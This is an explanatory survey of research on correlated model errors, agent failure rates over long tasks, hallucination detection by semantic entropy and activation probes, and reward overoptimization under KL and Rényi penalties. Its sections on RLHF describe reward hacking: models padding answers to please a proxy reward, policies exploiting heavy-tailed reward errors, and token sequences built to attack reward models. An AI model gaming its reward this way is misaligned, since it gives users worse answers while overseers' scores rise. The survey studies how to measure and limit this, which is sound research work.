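*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the poor result to shared errors. Unequal ability may also have contributed, since three models with independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% would reach only 87% by majority vote, less than the best model alone. The agreement on wrong options is more direct evidence that the models share misconceptions.

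*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that flaws in the test it used explained some of the near-unanimous agreement among models on wrong answers. All 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

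Repeated runs of one model can fail together too. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result every time.

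Voting therefore works well against occasional errors on steps a model usually gets right. It does not help when the model lacks the knowledge or skill, because the same wrong answer keeps winning. Methods that detect falsehoods by comparing a model's repeated answers have the same limitation. Before relying on several models to check one another, a developer has to measure both how often each model fails and how often they fail on the same cases.

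### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a 50% horizon of T then completes a task of length t with probability

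2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The thousand-step example follows the same law, with the probability of success halving every 69 steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

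In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. A constant failure rate would put the corresponding 80% horizon at 8.7 hours, but earlier measurements suggest this is too long. For Ord's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. His model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured one was 15. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

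| Assumption about the gap | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours |
| Four to six times shorter, as in METR's original paper | 4.5 to 6.8 hours |
| Declining failure rate (k = 0.6, explained below) | 4.1 hours |
| Same ratio as Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 hours |

On tasks beyond the 50% horizon, the constant failure rate instead underestimates success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks. This check is rough because the longer tasks may be of different kinds.

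Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve fitted METR's data better:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

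But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the others. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, the agent would complete only 31% of four-hour tasks (56% squared). The failure rate therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. They also cannot rule out a constant rate if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

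Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the rate within each task is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In the mixture above, both probabilities are 56%. If the rate falls during a task, two successes are no more likely than one success on a task twice as long, and if it rises, they are no less likely. For five leading models in METR's first dataset, Zhao found that both runs in a pair succeeded more often than a constant or falling rate would allow. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The calculation assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that a longer task is like a shorter one continued. Zhao notes that the same pattern could arise if human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and that settling the question would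 require testing the same task at several lengths.

Other evidence also indicates that human time is an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

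These uncertainties matter most when an agent has to be highly reliable. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, while Ord's later curve with k = 0.6 gives under 90 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

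## Detecting made-up answers with semantic entropy

A language model that doesn't know the answer to a question often makes one up, and it may make up a different one if asked again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) called such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. The voting methods in the previous section compare repeated answers to pick the most common one. Farquhar and colleagues compared such answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer, which doesn't require anyone else to know it.

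### Counting meanings instead of words

Entropy is a natural measure of how much a model's answers vary, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and many strings can express the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing. If a model has ten equally likely ways to answer, the entropy over strings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whether all ten name Paris or each names a different city.

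Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated the entropy over meanings, which they called semantic entropy, in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. It also gives one answer with very little randomness, which is the answer to be checked.
2. A second language model judges whether the answers entail one another, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The judge also sees the question, because "Paris" is a complete claim only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"
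3. A program calculates the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

The main version of the method calculates p(c) from the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, adjusted for their length. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in the group. It performed about as well, and it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

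Suppose that someone asks when a bridge opened, and that five answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and two mean 1929. The semantic entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. If all ten answers have different wordings, the entropy over strings is again 3.32 bits. The other 1.84 bits are the average uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is known. Since each string belongs to one group, the two parts always add up:

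H(words) = H(meaning) + H(words | meaning)

Semantic entropy keeps only the first part. Mutual entailment gives a workable definition of "the same meaning", which Weaver's semantic level lacked, but this definition can be too strict. When a model gave both "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, the method put the answers into different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

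Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives something other than its usual answer 10% of the time will still give the same answer all ten times in 35% of sets of ten.

### The results of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

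Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Asking the model to judge its own answer, after showing it several alternatives, scored 0.698. A classifier trained to recognize wrong answers from the model's activations scored 0.687, and it did worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy needs no examples of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling old ones.

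Longer texts needed an extra step, because a model writing a biography twice may describe the person's family in one version and their career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model to check itself. Farquhar and colleagues could not test a classifier on GPT-4's activations because OpenAI did not provide them.

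### Detectors that read activations

A year later, activation-based detectors did much better on long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to find made-up names, dates, citations and similar details. They had Claude check the details in thousands of long answers by searching the web, and used its verdicts as training labels. Their simplest detector, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also makes small adjustments to the model itself. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters:

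| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes can flag a detail while the model is writing it, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to answer the same question several times. But semantic entropy used no training labels, and on a smaller Llama model it matched the linear probe in mathematics and came close on trivia. The probes did worse on long answers if they were trained only on short ones, scoring about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

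Even the best probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. In a text with 90 correct details and 10 false ones, the probe would catch about seven of the false details and wrongly flag nine correct ones. The labels contain errors too. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

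In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) also found that activation-based detectors beat semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. However, detectors trained only on English did poorly in the other languages.

### Where the method stands now

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving each detector the same answers to judge. These are the average AUROC scores for question answering:

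| Detector | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, an activation probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy scored lower than entropy over strings, the measure it was meant to improve on. It also scored lower than SelfCheckGPT, which also uses repeated answers but tests whether the others support or contradict the one being checked. In mathematics, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62, perhaps because two worked solutions can reach the same result but differ in many details.

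Differences in setup may explain part of the reversal since 2024. Li and colleagues used newer models, sampled five answers instead of ten, and included multiple-choice questions, where wording varies little. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on part of each dataset before the test. No family of detectors was best in every case, and the main comparison covered only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Still, semantic entropy is now a standard baseline rather than the leading method. A developer who can read a model's activations and has labelled examples will usually do better with a probe.

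### Errors that a model repeats

Luce's objection to entropy in psychology applies here too. Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the answers about the bridge have an entropy of 1.49 bits whichever date is correct. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero and the model appears certain, even if the answer is wrong or deceptive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and said the method does not cover errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward.

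Such repeated errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have little or no entropy while some correct answers vary. More informatively, larger models made far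 fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of errors as models grow.

Training a model to reason before it answers may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the models got fewer problems wrong, but their wrong answers to the same problem agreed more often in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% to 51%. Althoubi did not measure semantic entropy, but when wrong answers match more often, there is less disagreement for it to measure.

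A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters made such an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In the test on Colombian law, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions, including those Llama got right, and a multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Adding this probe to one on the first model raised the scores on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Neither probe had trained on the dataset used for this test.

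Combining several measures of disagreement is less likely to solve the problem. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) found that individual scores, including semantic entropy, performed very differently across models and datasets. Its method compares each score for a new question with the scores for questions that the model is known to answer reliably. If only nine of 999 such questions score as high as the new one, the new score gets a value of 10/1,000, or 1%, counting the new question itself. The method flags a question when these values are low enough, with thresholds that limit the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed errors. Every score it combines measures how much the answers differ, so a unanimous wrong answer can pass them all.

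### When one false claim leads to another

In a long answer, a model's earlier sentences influence what it writes next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) examined how this affects later errors. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the largest model made a false claim 50% of the time after another false one, but 29% of the time after a true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

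Chakrabarti then measured the semantic entropy of the false claims, here converted to bits:

| Qwen3 model | First false claim in an answer | False claims directly after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 billion | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 8 billion | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The later claims had about 30% lower entropy, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to catch the first error but miss more of the later ones.

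Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model commits to its first false claim and then continues confidently from it. To study this, Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities for the next token, p, with those of a stronger model, r. Their disagreement about a token x is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log r(x)

The average of δ over the tokens the weaker model might choose is the KL divergence of p from r. Chakrabarti called the variance of δ "risk". At the first false claim, both the risk and the weaker model's entropy rose sharply. The entropy lost half its rise within one token, while the risk took three to five. A detector that uses only p cannot calculate the risk, because it also depends on r.

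In a further experiment, Chakrabarti reduced the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models from three families. This is good evidence that the disagreement contributes to later errors. However, the technique needs a stronger model running alongside the weaker one, and risk doesn't measure falsehood, since two models that share a misconception may not disagree at all.

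The semantic entropy finding doesn't depend on the stronger model, but it does depend on Claude's labels, which nobody checked by hand. Chakrabarti's adaptation of the measure could also explain part of the drop. For each claim, a program sorted 25 fresh answers to the original prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a later claim elaborates on an invented detail, most fresh answers will not mention it. With 23 neutral answers and two supporting ones, the entropy is only 0.40 bits, even though the model hardly ever repeats the claim. Low entropy in this test can therefore mean that most fresh answers don't mention the claim, rather than that they support it.

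### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026. Cross-entropy training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and biographers rarely write that they don't know a date. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had argued in 2024 that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data must make up some answers about rare facts. Chakrabarti objects that such accounts do not predict that one false claim will lead to more, or that this effect grows with model size.

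Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

The same rule could also make guesses harder to detect. Suppose the model's three dates for the bridge have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being correct. If the model picks dates at random with those probabilities, it will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, of the time. If it always gives the most likely date, it will be right 50% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours repeating one guess. This would reduce the semantic entropy from 1.49 bits to zero, but the model would still be wrong on half of such questions.

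Deducting points for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model with a 50% chance of being right would therefore score better by answering "I don't know".

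## Limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point

Scoring rules matter because developers train language models to raise scores. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

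The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. If the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that trained models wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been better. The paper uses "overoptimization" for the point at which optimizing the proxy further lowers true quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

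To limit the damage, developers usually keep the trained model close to the reference model, which is the model before reward training. They measure the distance by the KL divergence D(π‖π₀), where π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y and π(y) is the probability after training. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. Logarithms here are natural, so divergences are in nats.

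### The best policy within a budget

Suppose that a developer charges a price β for each nat of divergence and looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and the average is over the answers that π gives. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

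β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. A developer who sets a fixed limit on divergence from the starting model, instead of penalizing it, gets the same formula, with β chosen so that the divergence reaches the limit.

In an invented example, a model can give a plain answer, a useful answer or a long, wrong one. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −1.

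| Price β | Useful answer | Long, wrong answer | Divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 14% | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 58% | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.16 |

As the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks, the useful answer at first gains most of the probability that the plain answer loses. When the penalty is low, the wrong answer gets most of the probability because it has the highest proxy score, and true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

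Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. On this reading, the penalty arises naturally from approximating the Bayesian update, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring answers. But the "evidence" is only the reward model's score, and updating on a mistaken score leads to the result in the last row of the table.

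### Picking the best of n answers

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

To calculate the divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's u has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so the result is

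log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. Even for n = 60,000, it gives only about 10 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that for a finite set of answers with different scores, the formula is an upper limit on the divergence. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

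Best-of-n sampling can come close to the best policy for the same budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that the per-token divergence between them approaches zero as answers get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited context, that the reward is a sum of local scores, and that n grows exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would take about 22,000 samples.

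The budget also limits how much reward any method can gain. Suppose the reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a policy within K nats of the reference model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). A general inequality for KL divergence limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this over t gives the result. At 1.84 nats the limit is 1.92σ, and best-of-16 gains 1.77σ. For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the limit R√(K/2). These limits also apply to true quality if it has the same kind of distribution, but they don't guarantee that quality will rise at all.

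### Measuring overoptimization with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as training uses up the budget. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models to score well on a proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

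The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model and the method. On the first curve, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the curves because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them, but the first curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

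Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike any that the reward model had seen in training. The decline was gentler with larger proxy models. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, half of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true quality, so quality would keep rising.

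KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that the result for the penalty might depend on their training settings.

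### What later work changed

Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results give little reason to prefer that exact formula.

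In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality under best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.41 for n = 1, 0.63 for n = 3, 0.29 for n = 25 and 0.95 for n = 300, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

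In that case a developer can look for the peak. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the n at which further sampling stops helping, but it requires true scores, or scores from a more trusted judge, for a sample of answers. Another option is soft best-of-n sampling, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Aminian and colleagues found that this helped when the reward model was weak. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n sampling is better when the reward model is strong.

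Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the gain from M comparisons within a budget of K nats is at most

σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the most a policy can do is find the best of about 2pM relevant answers. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Data also has steeply diminishing returns: when data is the limit, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

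They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two logarithmic rules apart, although the predicted rule fit better for larger proxies. The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', whereas a real reward model generalizes between similar answers.

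### When the proxy makes enormous errors

All of these limits on the gain assume that extreme rewards are very rare or impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) dropped this assumption in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treating the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A quantity has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law such as 1/x³. They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy can reach any average proxy reward within any KL budget, however small. If true quality has a light tail, so that extreme values are exponentially rare, the possible gain in true quality shrinks to zero as the budget does.

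Suppose that for every large t, some nonsensical output mistakenly gets a proxy reward of t, and the reference model produces that output with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces one such output with probability 1/√t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average proxy reward rises by about t × 1/√t, or √t.

| Score of the output, t | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
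|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0045 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻³⁶ | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.00007 |

The proxy reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. People who used the model would see no improvement and would occasionally get nonsense.

The divergence is roughly the output's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. With a power law, this logarithm grows much more slowly than the score, so using rarer, higher-scoring outputs to raise the average score by a given amount requires less divergence. With a bell curve, an output that scores t standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about e^(−t²/2). Raising the average by one standard deviation with such outputs requires about t/2 nats, so rarer outputs require more divergence. Heavy tails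 also make Z infinite, so the formula for the best policy no longer works.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores did too, but it was unclear whether the larger model's did. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would move a language model 13.35 nats from its starting point and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Picking the best of about 1.7 million samples would move it the same distance.

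This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Even if it is, light tails alone don't guarantee that quality will rise. Kwa and colleagues' proof that true quality can rise without limit assumes that quality and error are independent as well as light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, most likely because errors depend on quality. For example, if a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, those answers will get the highest scores.

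Even with heavy tails, training may not find the harmful policies. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out unlimited gains. But a cap can introduce new errors. For example, a trading program with capped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Charging more for rare outputs

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers, so a single huge ratio can dominate the average. For the three policies in the last table, it is about 18, 37 and 55 nats, rising as the nonsensical output gets rarer, whereas KL divergence falls.

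If the Rényi divergence of order 2 of the trained model from the reference model is at most D, the average reward can rise by at most s√(e^D − 1), where s is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. This limit holds even for the power law above, because its standard deviation is finite. Zhang and colleagues proved limits for other orders and for a family of tails between the exponential and the power law.

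The experiments made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when a model was trained to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences.

These results support the theory, but the main test used artificial tails and measured true quality with another reward model. Zhang and colleagues also used the same penalty weight throughout, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. A limit on the proxy reward also does not ensure that true quality rises.

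### Average distance and rare harm

A KL budget limits how much a model's answers change on average, but not how much harm the change does. Suppose training raises the share of answers that begin with "Sure" from 10% to 90%. This change is harmless but uses 1.76 nats of the budget. Raising the probability of a command that deletes a company's records from one in a billion to one in a thousand uses only 0.013 nats, less than a hundredth as much, yet a model that handles a million requests would now issue the command about a thousand times.

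A budget of 1.84 nats would let a policy issue that command in about 10% of its answers. Best-of-16 sampling uses the same budget but cannot raise the probability above 16 in a billion, because it can choose the command only if one of the 16 samples contains it. Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore produce a rare output at very different rates. Gao and colleagues similarly noted that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter behaviour within a small budget.

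Rényi divergence would penalize the deletion command more than "Sure", 6.9 nats compared with 2.1. But it would penalize an equally rare and harmless joke just as much, because it too depends only on probabilities. Neither divergence includes a score for harm like Shannon's function ρ. In this kind of training, only the reward can represent harm, and the reward model learns about harm from human feedback, which can convey only limited information. A developer who needs to keep a particular output rare has to measure how often it occurs, or block it separately.

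## Human feedback and oversight as channels of limited capacity

A person who picks the better of two answers gives the developer at most one bit of information. A set of 100,000 comparisons therefore carries at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, and in practice less, because people make mistakes. Some researchers treat this feedback as a channel in Shannon's sense, with people's values as the source and an AI system as the receiver. They argue that if the channel has too little capacity to convey human values, no training method can make up for it.

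### How many bits it takes to identify someone's values

Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately a cell can identify a dose of TNF, also limits how accurately an AI system can identify a person's values from feedback. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely value profiles, each a full description of what a person might want. The system starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. If feedback conveys 4 bits about the profile, 6 bits of uncertainty remain, and the system has to guess which profile is correct.

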